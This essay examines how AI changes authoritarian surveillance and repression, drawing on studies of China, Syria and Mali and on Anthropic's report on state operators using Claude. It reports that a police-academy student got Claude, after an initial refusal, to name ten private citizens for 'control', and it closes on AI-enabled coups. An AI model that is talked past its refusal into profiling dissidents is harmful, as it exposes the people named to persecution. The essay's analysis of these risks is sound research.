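Asking can also be riskier than reading. Chinese chatbots commonly require a phone number to open an account, and Chinese phone numbers are tied to identity cards. So a question about a banned subject can leave a record of who asked it.

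## Surveillance with AI and the cost of repression

Police can't use a record of what somebody asked or wrote until they know who that person is and whether he matters. Finding out used to take so many people that most dictatorships never tried to watch everyone. *Digital Repression in Autocracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2020) cites an estimate that the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had one spy for every 66 citizens. At that ratio, a country of 25 million people would need about 380,000 spies.

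AI can now do much of this work. It might replace rule by fear, since a ruler who finds protest organizers early may no longer need to shoot at crowds, or it might only make rule by fear easier. Most of the evidence suggests the second. Police who know more about people arrest more of them, and regimes that adopt more digital tools have not become less violent.

### From a message to a summons

Surveillance leads to repression in four steps. The police collect data, identify the people in it, score the threat each person poses, and summon or arrest the ones who worry them most.

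Chinese police could track people and stop them from travelling before language models existed. Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, describes how, when a blacklisted petitioner (a person who takes complaints about local officials to a higher authority) booked a ticket to Beijing, a surveillance system notified police in the petitioner's home town, who sent officers to stop the trip. But this worked only for people already on the blacklist.

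AI contributes least to collecting data, since cameras, ticket offices and phone companies do that without it. Language models help mainly by writing the software that links these sources, a job that used to take a team of engineers.

Identification means attaching a name to a face or an anonymous account. Face recognition compares a face in a video with millions of identity photographs, which no officer could do by hand.

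AI may change scoring the most, because a language model can judge whether a post is a joke, a complaint or a call to gather. In Xinjiang, according to Carrozza and colleagues, the Chinese state combined biometric data and phone tracking with AI risk scores for the Uyghur population, on a previously unimaginable scale. These systems also flag innocent people.

An AI model can draft a summons, but an officer still has to deliver it, and Lian (2026) stresses in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that officers may refuse. So as the steps before delivery become nearly free, the number of willing officers increasingly limits how many people a regime can repress.

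### What one person can now do

Anthropic's September 2026 report also describes a series of surveillance operations that the company found among Claude users between January and July.

The largest case was in Mali, where a single user, probably an independent consultant in the capital, built a national surveillance platform for the state intelligence service and used Claude for most of the engineering. The platform covers all three of the country's mobile networks, with about 25 million SIM cards, and can produce a dossier on any phone number. The user designed it to get around Malian laws that require a court order for some of these records. Claude designed and wrote software but did not analyze the dossiers. The platform uses models that run on the agency's own premises, so it kept working after Anthropic closed the user's account.

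The platform can reach 25 million SIM cards, but outsiders don't know how many dossiers officers have requested. If 100 officers each read 20 dossiers a day, they would need 34 years to read one for every SIM card. An agency with this system can look up anyone, but it still has to choose whom to look up.

In China, one operator used Claude to compile dossiers on Catholic cardinals, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. The operator appeared to run a desk for the state's religious-affairs apparatus. According to Anthropic, the unit once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month. If each investigation took an analyst half a day, 2,000 a month would require about 48 analysts. Anthropic could see how many reports the office produced, but their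 quality is much harder to judge.

Another Chinese case came closer to an arrest. A police academy student working on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent, got Claude, after an initial refusal, to go from a report about local unrest to guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". The guidance assigned them to categories that included stopping their petitions, summoning them for a coercive talk, and closely monitoring their movements and communications. The student's exercise may have had no consequences, but a local state security bureau linked to the same operation was already producing daily briefings with Claude and had written a manual so that the rest of the bureau could do the same.

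An Iranian organization with seven departments and offices across the provinces claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, or about 17 a day in a country of some 90 million people. HRANA counted more than eight times that many arrests after the protests of January 2026. If the claim is accurate, the organization was selecting individuals rather than watching the population. Its staff also had Claude analyze 155,216 tweets, from which they picked 39 opposition accounts to monitor.

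In some cases AI replaced rare skills more than large numbers of staff. A Chinese operator who knew no Arabic used Claude to hold conversations in Syrian dialect over several days while trying to recruit informants against Uyghur fighters in Syria. A contractor preparing briefings for Chinese officials processed only about 15 to 30 foreign news articles a day. One person could read that many, so most of the labor saved was in translating the articles and rewriting them in official language.

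Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*) that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without fundamentally changing whom governments target. The cases fit this description, since nearly all the state-aligned operators were watching groups their governments had pursued for years. They did not need Anthropic's most powerful models, and all of them used less capable ones.

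Klein's claim about targets is weaker than his claim about cost, because a company sees only its own platform. Anthropic's investigators can recognize an account that compiles files on Falun Gong, but they would have more trouble noticing one that compiles files on teachers or bus drivers. Klein said some operators had switched to open-weight models after Anthropic's safeguards hindered them. The Malian platform also makes it possible to investigate people who would never have been worth an analyst's time. Governments may be watching the same people as before because AI is new to them and they began with the lists they had.

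### Better information and more arrests

Most of the empirical evidence is about older technology, such as databases, cameras and face recognition. Nobody seems to have measured yet whether language models lead to more arrests. But the studies of older technology test whether a regime that learns more about its citizens represses them more or less.

Xu starts from the premise that citizens of a dictatorship hide their opinions for fear of punishment, so the police can't tell the few who would organize a protest from the many who merely grumble. The ruler therefore spends money on things that please everybody, such as welfare and public services, to keep the grumblers from joining protests.

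Suppose a county has 2,000 known complainers, 20 of whom could organize a protest. Welfare that would keep the rest from joining costs 1 million yuan, and detaining one person costs 10,000. If the police can't tell which 20 could organize, they would have to detain all 2,000, at a cost of 20 million yuan, so welfare is cheaper. If software narrows the list to 40 people, detaining them costs 400,000 yuan, and the county saves money by doing that and cutting welfare. The number of arrests rises from zero to 40, although each arrest costs the same as before.

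Xu tested this on about 2,860 Chinese counties, using the staggered rollout of the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance program. By 2005, about 40 prefectures, each containing several counties, had finished the first phase, which consisted mainly of population databases, tools for tracking identity cards, and internet monitoring. Xu compared the change in spending in their counties with the change elsewhere over the same years, and found that counties with the new systems spent 11.6% more on police, prosecutors and courts. A more cautious method gave 3.6%, and Xu treats the two figures as the upper and lower limits of the effect. Neither includes the cost of the surveillance system itself, most of which the central government paid.

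Spending on welfare and agriculture grew more slowly in these counties than elsewhere. Including a small difference in education, the shortfall was about 60% larger than the extra spending on security. Xu therefore argues that the police were not simply taking money from other departments. Local governments seem to have decided they had less need to please people.

For the second phase, which added street cameras, Xu counted political prisoners using a US congressional commission's database, with 4,531 usable detentions between 2006 and 2017. The 660 pilot counties each detained about 0.1 more people a year than other counties did. The average was 0.13, so political detentions almost doubled. Across all the pilot counties, that is only about 63 more recorded detentions a year. The database surely misses many cases, but even several times that number would be a very small share of the population,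 as we would expect if cameras help the police choose whom to arrest.

The difference had disappeared by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest or that people had learned to hide, but cannot tell which. The evidence that the cameras affected public services is also weak. Xu found 2.4% fewer hospital beds and 4.7% less grain in the pilot counties than the comparison predicts, but no clear effect on welfare centers or school enrollment. Grain output may have been lower because local governments supported farmers less, or because the pilot counties were urbanizing faster.

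### Fewer protests and fewer patrols

More arrests don't necessarily mean fewer protests, because arrests can make people angry. To study this question, *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combines government procurement records of Chinese police purchases of face recognition with news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats between 2014 and 2020.

Police bought more face recognition in the three months after unrest in their area. A simple comparison would therefore show the most AI in the places with the most unrest, and might suggest that AI causes protest. To avoid this error, Beraja and colleagues used the weather, which affects whether people protest and which police can't control. The researchers tested whether rain, thunder and wind conditions that usually favor unrest led to less of it where police already had more AI.

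An increase of one standard deviation in police AI cut the effect of the weather on unrest by about a quarter. Where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras without face recognition made no difference, and neither did AI bought by hospitals, schools and other agencies. The last two results make it less likely that well-run local governments simply had both more technology and less unrest.

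The estimate for AI alone is not very precise. In the simplest version it is significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than most researchers prefer, though it is statistically stronger with controls for population. Although the weather is random, police do not buy AI at random. Beraja and colleagues say that China's stability does not yet rest mainly on AI.

They also found that police departments hired fewer people a year after buying the technology, and that a larger share of the recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This matches the labor saving that Anthropic saw with language models, but the evidence comes from staffing records rather than operators' claims. Departments that need fewer patrol officers also have fewer people who might refuse an order.

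Protest could have fallen in these places because the police detained the organizers or because people knew about the cameras and stayed home. Either would look the same in the data, but only the second depends on the public's fear.

### Whether violence falls

Xu expects surveillance to make mass violence less necessary, because a regime that stops a protest before it starts doesn't have to break it up. Frantz and colleagues tested whether digital tools replaced violence in dictatorships from 2000 to 2017. They built an index of digital repression from experts' ratings of how far each government monitored and censored social media, filtered the internet, or shut either down.

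When the digital repression index rose by one unit, slightly more than a standard deviation, the chance that a dictatorship would see any protest in a given year fell by 4 to 6 percentage points, from 58%. But torture and political killings tended to increase along with digital repression. Frantz and colleagues found no sign that the violence came first, and they conclude that digital tools help regimes use force against the people they want to target. In Egypt, the government put spyware on dissidents' phones and used what it learned to arrest at least 33 of them from 2016 on.

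This is the best cross-country evidence against the idea that surveillance replaces violence, but it has two weaknesses. First, the index includes internet shutdowns, which need no AI and often accompany massacres, as in Iran in January 2026. Second, the expert ratings of digital repression and violence come from the same research project, and an expert who thinks badly of a regime may rate it worse on both. Frantz and colleagues did check their result against a separate measure of state violence.

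Their evidence on how long regimes last is mixed. Dictatorships with more digital repression were about 1.3 percentage points less likely to collapse in a given year, when the average risk was 3.7%. But a regime that increased its own digital repression did not become measurably less likely to collapse.

Surveillance can also change whom a regime kills. Gohdes (2014) found that during Syria's civil war, one killing in four targeted a particular person in provinces with full internet access, compared with fewer than one in ten in provinces with none. Frantz and colleagues cite a later article by Gohdes as evidence that the Syrian government chose its victims more selectively where it could spy on people online, and killed more indiscriminately where it could not.

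Another possible explanation is that the government kept the internet running in areas it controlled, where its police could go to a person's door, and cut it off in areas it was shelling. Gohdes's early figures also measure the targeted share of killings, which could rise because the army shelled less, with no increase in targeted killing. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the simple claim that better information makes a regime gentler, because Syria's government had good information in some provinces and used it to decide whom to kill.

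The studies disagree less than they seem to. Xu's claim is about violence against crowds, while Frantz and colleagues measure torture, often of people the police have already picked out. A regime could shoot at fewer crowds while torturing more detainees.

### Buying and building the systems

Repression at home has made Chinese surveillance companies more competitive abroad. Beraja and colleagues followed companies after they won a first police contract in an area that had just seen unrest. Within two years, each had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, including commercial ones, and was about three times as likely to start exporting. They suggest that the contracts helped by giving companies money and access to government data. However, they found only 176 export deals for 7,837 face-recognition companies.

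The buyers include many states that could not have developed such systems. Global Voices' *How AI is upgrading African dictatorship* (2026) cites a March 2026 study by the Institute of Development Studies and the African Digital Rights Network, which reports that 11 African governments have together spent more than $2 billion on AI surveillance. According to Frantz and colleagues, the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei had supplied surveillance technology to more than a dozen authoritarian regimes by 2020. Israeli companies had reportedly sold spying software to others, including Angola, Bahrain, Kazakhstan and Nicaragua. In June 2026 Anthropic closed the account of a vendor that it identified as S2T, an Israeli-Singaporean company. The vendor was building a system, still at the pilot stage, to sort social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf by place, social group and political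 leaning, probably for Arabic-speaking customers.

Buying a surveillance system doesn't prove that it works. In Beraja's study, face recognition helped Chinese police much more when they also had good cameras. A government without reliable identity records or trained analysts would probably gain less from the same software.

Language models may change this trade because a state can now build some of what it used to import. Mali's intelligence service got its platform from one consultant with a Claude subscription, though the country still had to supply the computers and access to its phone networks. A locally built system is likely to be cheaper, and it leaves no export contract for journalists or sanctions officials to find.

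### Quiet coercion under both kinds of rule

Better surveillance lets a ruler punish less harshly, because deterrence depends on both the likelihood of punishment and its severity. A 1% chance of 20 years in prison and a 40% chance of six months both give an expected sentence of 0.2 years. A ruler whose cameras and software catch 40% of dissidents can deter people about as well with six-month detentions as he did with 20-year sentences when he caught 1%. He will look milder, even though he detains 40 times as many people.

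Looking milder protects an informational autocrat's reputation for competence. Xu adds that visible repression can deprive the police of information, because citizens who see people punished for what they say online stop saying it. So the ruler has an incentive to publicize a few cases as a warning and hide the surveillance. In Hong Kong, according to HRF's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter 13*, a man received 14 months in prison for wearing a T-shirt with a protest slogan. A sentence like that warns others without revealing how the police watch people.

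However, a government that hides its surveillance gives up deterrence. It can still remove organizers, but people can't fear surveillance they don't know about. Nandong, in *State surveillance and collective dissent*, examines this trade-off with a formal model. In the model, citizens expect a better-informed government to repress more, which makes them afraid. But when citizens also have public information, surveillance can help them coordinate and increase dissent. Guo and Kostka, in *Knowing Is Disturbing*, note that authoritarian states largely conceal digital surveillance and censorship, and use propaganda to make them seem normal. They use a survey experiment and 50 interviews to examine how people react emotionally when they learn about these controls. An informational autocrat has the most reason to avoid this reaction, while a fear dictator may welcome it.

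States also have reason to keep their coercion quiet when their critics live abroad. Transnational repression is a state's surveillance, intimidation or silencing of critics in other countries. ECNL (2026) quotes a definition proposed by the European Parliament that includes threats against activists' families. Chinese police can't serve a summons in Vancouver, but the state security bureau in Anthropic's report sought the route of a pro-democracy march there. The operator seeking informants in Syria singled out Uyghurs with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom only the police in China could threaten. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Is Powering Transnational Repression* adds that face recognition in public places deters people from attending protests and community gatherings, and that such cases are hard to document because the targets often face serious risks if they report them.

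Quiet coercion doesn't have to involve the police. In 2004 Hugo Chávez's government in Venezuela obtained the names of several million voters who had signed a petition to remove him from office, and distributed them throughout the bureaucracy in an easy-to-use program called Maisanta. Xu cites research showing that the earnings of the people it identified as opponents fell by 5%, and their employment rate by 1.3 percentage points. Guriev and Treisman count Chávez as an informational autocrat, and their figures for repression leave out lost jobs. Yet Venezuelans who knew about the list had good reason to fear signing another petition.

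Hugo Chávez's government used the signatures on a recall petition to identify his opponents. A government with a language model could compile a similar list from what people write online, and people who lost their jobs because of it might never find out why.

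## Whether AI helps autocrats stay in power longer

A list of opponents helps a ruler stay in power only if it names the right people and the officials who act on it stay loyal. AI can get the names wrong, because any system that sorts millions of people flags some harmless ones and misses some dangerous ones. It may help the ruler more by keeping his officials loyal. They are also a bigger danger to him than opponents outside the regime, since insiders bring down most authoritarian leaders, as Yoo and Moon note in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses* (2025).

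Nobody seems to have shown yet that AI has helped an autocracy stay in power longer. Regimes that use more digital repression have lasted longer than others, but the best data end in 2017, and the link may exist because durable regimes buy more of the technology.

### A million people and ten threats

Anastasopoulos and Lian use the term "calibration dilemma" for the choice of how suspicious a person must look before the system flags them. Their example is a population of a million with ten real threats. A system that is 99% accurate catches all or nearly all of the ten, but it also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, about 10,000 people. Only about one flagged person in a thousand is a real threat, so the police must either ignore the alerts or wear themselves out chasing harmless people, who will resent it.

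Greater accuracy changes the arithmetic, although Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that "no amount of processing power" can do so and that better AI can't solve this problem. At 99.99%, the system flags about 100 harmless people along with the ten threats, so one flagged person in eleven is a real threat. If an officer needs three days to look into each name, 10,010 names would occupy about 137 officers for a year, and 110 would occupy one or two. The police could quietly watch all 110 without arresting anybody.

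The ruler may not need a better model. If the police put the 10,000 flagged people through a second test that is also 99% accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, about 100 harmless people would remain flagged. In practice the two tests would share some mistakes. For example, both would probably flag a comedian who jokes about the president.

He can also set a stricter threshold. The table below uses the same million people and assumes the system gives each of them a suspicion score. The scores of harmless people and of real threats form two bell curves of equal width, which are further apart when the system is better. The loose setting flags harmless people at the same rate as it misses real threats, and the strict one flags only one harmless person in 10,000.

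| Accuracy at the loose setting | Setting | Harmless people flagged | Threats caught, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | Loose | 67,000 | 9 |
| 93% | Strict | 100 | 2 |
| 99% | Loose | 10,000 | 10 |
| 99% | Strict | 100 | 8 |
| 99.99% | Either | 100 | 10 |

With the weakest system, the dilemma is as bad as Anastasopoulos and Lian describe, because the ruler must harass 67,000 people or miss most of his real opponents. With the 99% system, he can cut false alarms a hundredfold and still catch eight of the ten opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian are right that no setting is perfect, since some trade-off remains at every level of accuracy, but the trade-off can become small enough for the ruler to accept.

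The harm a false alarm does to an autocrat also depends on how the regime responds. A false alarm that only leads an analyst to read someone's file won't provoke protest. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that a regime can avoid automatic punishments by having people check each alert, but that this checking becomes a bottleneck. The bottleneck is serious with 10,000 alerts but minor with 110.

The dilemma therefore depends on whether real systems can predict dissent that accurately. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well when the police already have a suspect and want to confirm his identity. For example, in 2019 the Moscow subway's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin, who had demonstrated alone. Picking future opponents out of millions of people with no record is much harder, and there are good reasons to doubt that AI will ever do it with 99.99% accuracy.

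### Citizens and officials spoil the data

A model is trained on past behavior, but people change their behavior once they know it is being used against them. If the police treat certain words or routes as suspicious, organizers avoid them. Anastasopoulos and Lian connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Protesters in Hong Kong used umbrellas, masks and laser pointers against cameras, and activists elsewhere leave their phones at home.

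An organizer who stays off the phone, posts nothing in public and avoids stations with cameras is hard to find, but also has trouble reaching people. Carrozza and colleagues, who doubt that AI is a cure-all for autocrats, accept that surveillance has made it significantly harder for dissidents to organize anonymously. So surveillance may still protect the regime when it loses track of its targets, because they had to become less effective to escape it.

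Officials distort the data. Local governments have reason to leave incidents out of their reports when the central government demands stability, and to find threats that aren't there when it demands vigilance. A model trained on such reports might learn that the worst-governed counties are the calmest. Companies that sell surveillance systems add to the problem by overstating how reliable their products are.

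Subordinates have long lied to dictators. Anastasopoulos and Lian worry that a ruler may trust a number from a computer more than a governor's letter because it looks more objective. But software can also catch a governor's lie, for instance by comparing his report of a quiet month with phone records that show a crowd outside his office. Whether AI leaves the ruler better informed probably depends on whether he has sources that his officials don't control.

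Fear also deprives a regime of information that its officials could not have falsified. A censor can archive the posts it deletes, but not the posts that people were too frightened to write. Yang calls this the "authoritarian data problem" in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*. The more a regime represses its citizens, the less its AI can learn from what they say.

Eddie Yang, a political scientist, tested the idea with an AI experiment and a dataset on censorship in China. According to his summary, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), AI censored less accurately where past censorship and repression had been greater, and its accuracy dropped further in a crisis, when people reveal what they really think.

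The drop in the share of critical posts that a censorship model removes during a crisis matters most for a ruler's survival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model removes 95% of 10,000 critical posts in an ordinary week, so 500 get through. In a crisis, people write a million critical posts and the model removes only 85% of them, so 150,000 get through in the week when they can do the ruler the most harm.

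Yang found that more data doesn't easily fix the problem, and in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* he says the same about better algorithms and more computing power. But he also found that material from the free world makes an autocrat's censorship AI more accurate. This finding weakens his conclusion for today's language models, because developers have trained them on huge amounts of text from countries where people write freely. A censor who starts from such a model doesn't have to teach it to recognize an angry complaint about the police.

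The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also sees limits to this remedy, noting that users keep inventing puns, euphemisms and homophones to avoid detection. An exile in Toronto can write openly what someone in Chengdu has to hint at, so the exile's posts only partly show what those hints look like. Yang's problem probably remains, in a smaller form, because a regime can get examples of open dissent from abroad but has to learn from its own citizens' posts how they disguise dissent.

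### The Health Code and the blank sheets of paper

Anastasopoulos and Lian's main case is China's pandemic controls. The Health Code, which ran on major platforms such as Alibaba's, gave each person a green, yellow or red status. A change of color could stop somebody from traveling, entering a public place or leaving home. People's codes turned red and they went into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal.

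In 2022 a corruption scandal set off a run on rural banks in Henan province. Local officials reportedly turned depositors' health codes red to stop them from travelling to protest. People who had accepted the code as a health measure saw that officials could also use it to stop protests.

In October 2022, banners attacking the surveillance state and the "dictator" appeared on Sitong Bridge in Beijing. In November, the White Paper protests, named for the blank sheets protesters held up, spread through several cities. On December 7, the government announced its biggest easing of restrictions since the pandemic began. The authorities also detained or pressured some protesters and suppressed public discussion of what had happened. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this sequence of tightening, backlash and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash".

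The case supports only part of their theory. The wrongful quarantines were false alarms of the kind they describe, but the Henan codes were deliberate abuse, which a more accurate system would not have prevented. The Health Code also was not designed to predict dissent. People were angry about lockdowns, and local economies and the administrations enforcing the lockdowns were under great strain, so the government might have loosened its rules that winter even without the protests.

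The White Paper protests show a different limit. Anastasopoulos and Lian say that the surveillance system was designed to identify individuals and struggled with a crowd moved by a shared grievance. Many people who held up blank paper in November probably weren't threats that a model could have detected in September. The table above is based on the assumption that ten particular people are dangerous and the rest aren't. That assumption fails when a policy angers everyone at once, and even 99.99% accuracy at finding organizers wouldn't help much.

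Even so, the regime stayed in power after giving up the policy. Once the protests had given police names and faces to look for, they could find people, and the protests didn't return on that scale. A ruler who can't predict an uprising is still better off if he can identify most of those who joined it.

Anastasopoulos and Lian think that much of AI's power over citizens is a "panopticon bluff". The panopticon was the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's design for a round prison in which one guard could observe any inmate at any time. Inmates would behave because they could not tell whether the guard was watching. A government can get the same obedience with a press release that exaggerates what its cameras can do.

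They consider this obedience fragile. Citizens who pretend to be loyal deceive the ruler as well as the police, so he may not know how angry they are. Other researchers have found in experiments that people are less willing to defer to an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In Tehran, women kept defying the dress code after the government installed cameras to enforce it.

But the results of those experiments may not carry over to a police state. People lose nothing by rejecting a forecasting program after it errs, whereas someone whom a camera misidentifies may still go to jail. The Henan codes showed that the system was arbitrary, and arbitrary punishment can frighten people more than accurate punishment. In the Chinese data from Beraja and colleagues, police purchases of face recognition did reduce unrest, and the effect lasted several years, even if it relied on a bluff about what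 the technology could do.

### Choosing between loyal officials and capable ones

A ruler needs generals, police chiefs and ministers, but the most capable of them are also the most dangerous to him, because a general who can win a war can also lead a coup. Dictators have therefore tended to promote loyal but mediocre people. Political scientists call this the loyalty-competence trade-off, and it is one reason dictatorships often govern badly and mishandle crises.

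In an invented example, a ruler who expects a crisis must choose between two ministers. The capable one has a 0.9 chance of handling the crisis but a 0.3 chance of betraying him, so the ruler's chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. The mediocre one has a 0.7 chance of handling it and a 0.05 chance of betraying him, which gives 0.67. The ruler picks the mediocre one. If monitoring catches half of all plots in time, his chances become 0.77 with the capable minister and 0.68 with the mediocre one. He then picks the capable one, and his government is both better and safer.

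Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, made the general argument in Foreign Affairs in the fall of 2026. In his own account of the article, Gunitsky explains that a ruler can use AI to escape the trade-off in two ways, by watching subordinates more closely or by replacing them.

Their example of monitoring is China's Zero Trust system, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. The system could detect a change in an official's spending without relying on informants, who have interests of their own. But in 2019 local governments began to roll it back under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored.

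Gunitsky suspects that Zero Trust worked too well. A ruler may not want such a system to work perfectly, because many autocrats keep officials loyal partly by letting them steal. A program that exposes every theft forces the ruler either to punish people whose support he needs or to show that he knew and did nothing. He might prefer software that finds plots and overlooks embezzlement, but Zero Trust is evidence only about embezzlement. Two colonels who plot on a walk leave far fewer traces than embezzlement, which shows up in land and bank records.

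Nagawa, in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, is more worried than Gunitsky. She argues that civil servants have been able to resist abuses of power because politicians couldn't see everything they did or thought. States now collect more data on their own officials, and AI can merge records once kept in separate systems, so leaders can identify and punish large numbers of people they consider disloyal. Her cases come from democracies as well as autocracies, so her argument also bears on how autocracies begin. An elected leader who wants to escape the next election first has to overcome the officials who would stop him.

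Replacing officials would remove the danger more completely. Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its news anchors are generated by AI, and that such anchors need no salary and won't get arrested. They also won't protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did soon after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when she walked onto a live Russian news broadcast with an anti-war sign.

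Governments have announced much larger plans. In 2025 Russia's digital development minister said that AI could replace half or slightly more of the country's officials. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies, announced that autonomous AI agents would take over half of the federal government's operations within two years.

These are announcements, and "half of operations" could mean many things. Renewing driving licenses counts as an operation, but the clerks who do it were never a threat to the rulers. The UAE also has an ordinary reason to automate, which is to provide services with fewer staff. The plan would make the rulers safer only if it extended to the jobs of the officers who guard them or the analysts who decide what they hear.

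The people who use force are the hardest to replace, and they can still refuse orders, as Lian's article in the Journal of Democracy stresses. So far, AI has reduced the number of people a ruler needs to read, translate and search, but he still depends on his soldiers, and may depend on them more than before.

### Depending on a few engineers

Gunitsky and Schneier think the attempt to escape from subordinates fails for another reason. AI systems need engineers to build, maintain and retrain them, and the ruler can't judge the engineers' work, so he replaces a large group of people he distrusts with a small group he understands even less. They call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman emperors' bodyguards, who by the second century were selling the throne to the highest bidder.

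The engineers would have power over the ruler because they decide which threats the system flags and how it presents them. When Yevgeny Prigozhin, the head of the mercenary company Wagner, sent his fighters toward Moscow in June 2023, Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. In a future mutiny, Gunitsky and Schneier write, engineers who had struck a deal with the challenger could delay the alerts by a few hours.

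They cite Russia's treatment of its programmers as evidence that regimes already feel this dependence. When IT specialists began leaving in 2022, the Kremlin offered them deferments from military service, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidized their mortgages. When Putin ordered a mobilization that fall, IT workers received full waivers.

The Russian example shows that programmers were scarce and valuable, but not that the Kremlin feared them, because any country losing skilled workers during a war would have reason to do the same. Engineers could help a coup by delaying a warning, but they have no troops, so somebody else would have to carry it out. A ruler can also protect himself, for example by giving two rival agencies separate systems and comparing their reports. Dictators have long kept several secret services for this purpose.

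A ruler who uses AI still depends on the people who run it, and fewer people know its secrets. If ten engineers run a system that replaced a thousand analysts, a plotter has far fewer people to win over, but the ruler also has only ten people to watch and reward. It isn't obvious which effect is larger, and no regime is known to have fallen because its engineers switched sides.

The argument also depends on how much human upkeep the systems need. Gunitsky assumes they will need engineers for the foreseeable future, but mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced they would soon run themselves. In that case the ruler would be trusting the systems, or whoever trained them. Most autocracies will get these systems from a foreign company, whose government may be able to cut off access.

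### How long digital autocracies last

The typical dictatorship lasted about ten years between 1946 and 2000 and has lasted nearly 25 since then, according to Democracy Digest's summary of a Foreign Affairs article by Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright. If the risk of collapse were the same every year, those averages would correspond to annual risks of about 10% and 4%. The three political scientists think digital tools are part of the reason dictatorships now last longer, because these tools help rulers deal with mass protest, now the most significant threat to the typical regime.

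The increase began long before language models, and the tools aren't its only possible cause. The number of non-democracies fell by more than a third between 1977 and 2015, and the regimes that disappeared were probably the weaker ones. If five fragile dictatorships each have a 20% chance of collapsing in a given year and five sturdy ones each have a 2% chance, the average risk is 11%. Once the fragile ones have gone, the average falls to 2%, although none of the survivors has become less likely to collapse.

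Frantz and colleagues come closer to testing the tools themselves. They found a 1.3-point difference in a regime's yearly risk of collapse, against an average of 3.7%. If the risk is constant from year to year, that difference would lengthen a regime's expected life from 27 years to 42.

But the link between digital repression and regime survival comes from comparing different regimes, and a regime that increased its own digital repression did not become measurably safer. We would expect this pattern if something else, such as oil revenue or a well-organized ruling party, makes some regimes both durable and able to afford the technology. We would also expect it if the tools do help but few regimes changed their use of them enough between 2000 and 2017 to measure the effect.

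Reverse causation can also hide a real benefit to the ruler. Political Violence at a Glance's *Are Digital Technologies Helping Autocrats Stay in Power?* (2022) explains that governments decide how much to spend on preventing dissent based on what they expect their opponents to do. A ruler who expects an uprising buys more surveillance. If he then falls anyway, the surveillance looks useless in the data, though he might have fallen sooner without it. So comparisons between regimes could exaggerate the effect of digital tools, while comparisons within them could understate it.

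It will take years of data to detect any effect of generative AI on how long autocracies last. The V-Dem Institute counted 92 autocracies at the end of 2025. If each had a 3.7% annual risk of collapse, we would expect about 14 to collapse in four years. If AI cut that risk by 1.3 percentage points in all of them, we would expect about nine. Chance alone often produces a gap of five, so even an effect that large could go unnoticed. For some time, studies of how police and censors use AI will be more informative than counts of fallen regimes.

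### Hungary's election of April 2026

Viktor Orbán had governed Hungary since 2010, and his allies owned or controlled most of the country's media. The V-Dem Institute had classified Hungary as an autocracy for several years. Voters removed him from office in the April 2026 parliamentary election.

Feldstein and Joshi attribute the result partly to the exposure of corruption and partly to new communication channels outside the state-controlled media. Péter Magyar, whose Tisza party led the opposition, had belonged to the governing elite and became famous in 2024 by denouncing it in an interview on an independent YouTube channel. He closely fits Guriev and Treisman's description of the main danger to a spin dictator, a member of the informed elite who reaches the public and whom the dictator can neither buy nor silence.

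Voters could also see the state of the economy for themselves. Hungary's inflation had exceeded 25% in early 2023, and growth afterwards was weak. A government can blame high prices on a war or on Brussels, as Orbán's did, but it can't hide them from the people paying them. The poor economy might have beaten Orbán even without independent media, or at least made people readier to listen to them.

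Orbán's defeat shows that dominating the media isn't enough to keep a ruler in office, but it is weaker evidence about AI. Hungary was one of the six countries where Beacken, Trauthig and Woolley interviewed people about how political elites use generative AI, so the technology was available to Orbán's side. He still lost, but nobody can say whether he would have lost by more without AI, and the opposition could use it too.

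The opposition in Hungary also had favorable conditions. The country belongs to the European Union, its internet was open, and Orbán neither kept his main rival off the ballot nor used force to stay in power. Turkey's Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who also dominated the media, won in 2023. Five months earlier, a court had sentenced Istanbul's mayor, one of his strongest potential challengers, to prison and a ban from politics. The mayor was appealing and could still legally have run, but the opposition chose somebody else. Iran's rulers used live ammunition against mass protests in January 2026. A spin dictator can lose an election only if he holds a real one and accepts the count, and if he does both, people may reasonably wonder whether he was a dictator at all. Many regimes that manipulate the news can still refuse to leave office, and AI that helps with policing makes that easier.

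### What a permanent autocracy would require

Some writers make a much stronger claim, that advanced AI could let a regime last forever. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by the research organization Forethought, sets out the central step, which is that even dictators today rely on people who can refuse orders, while an AI workforce loyal to a single leader would not refuse. Dario Amodei similarly says that today's autocracies are limited by how cruel their enforcers are willing to be.

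Forethought's report is about AI systems that surpass the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Such systems would be far more capable than the software in Mali or Henan, so evidence about today's surveillance can neither confirm nor refute the report's forecast. The report also covers established democracies, where a small group could use these systems to seize power.

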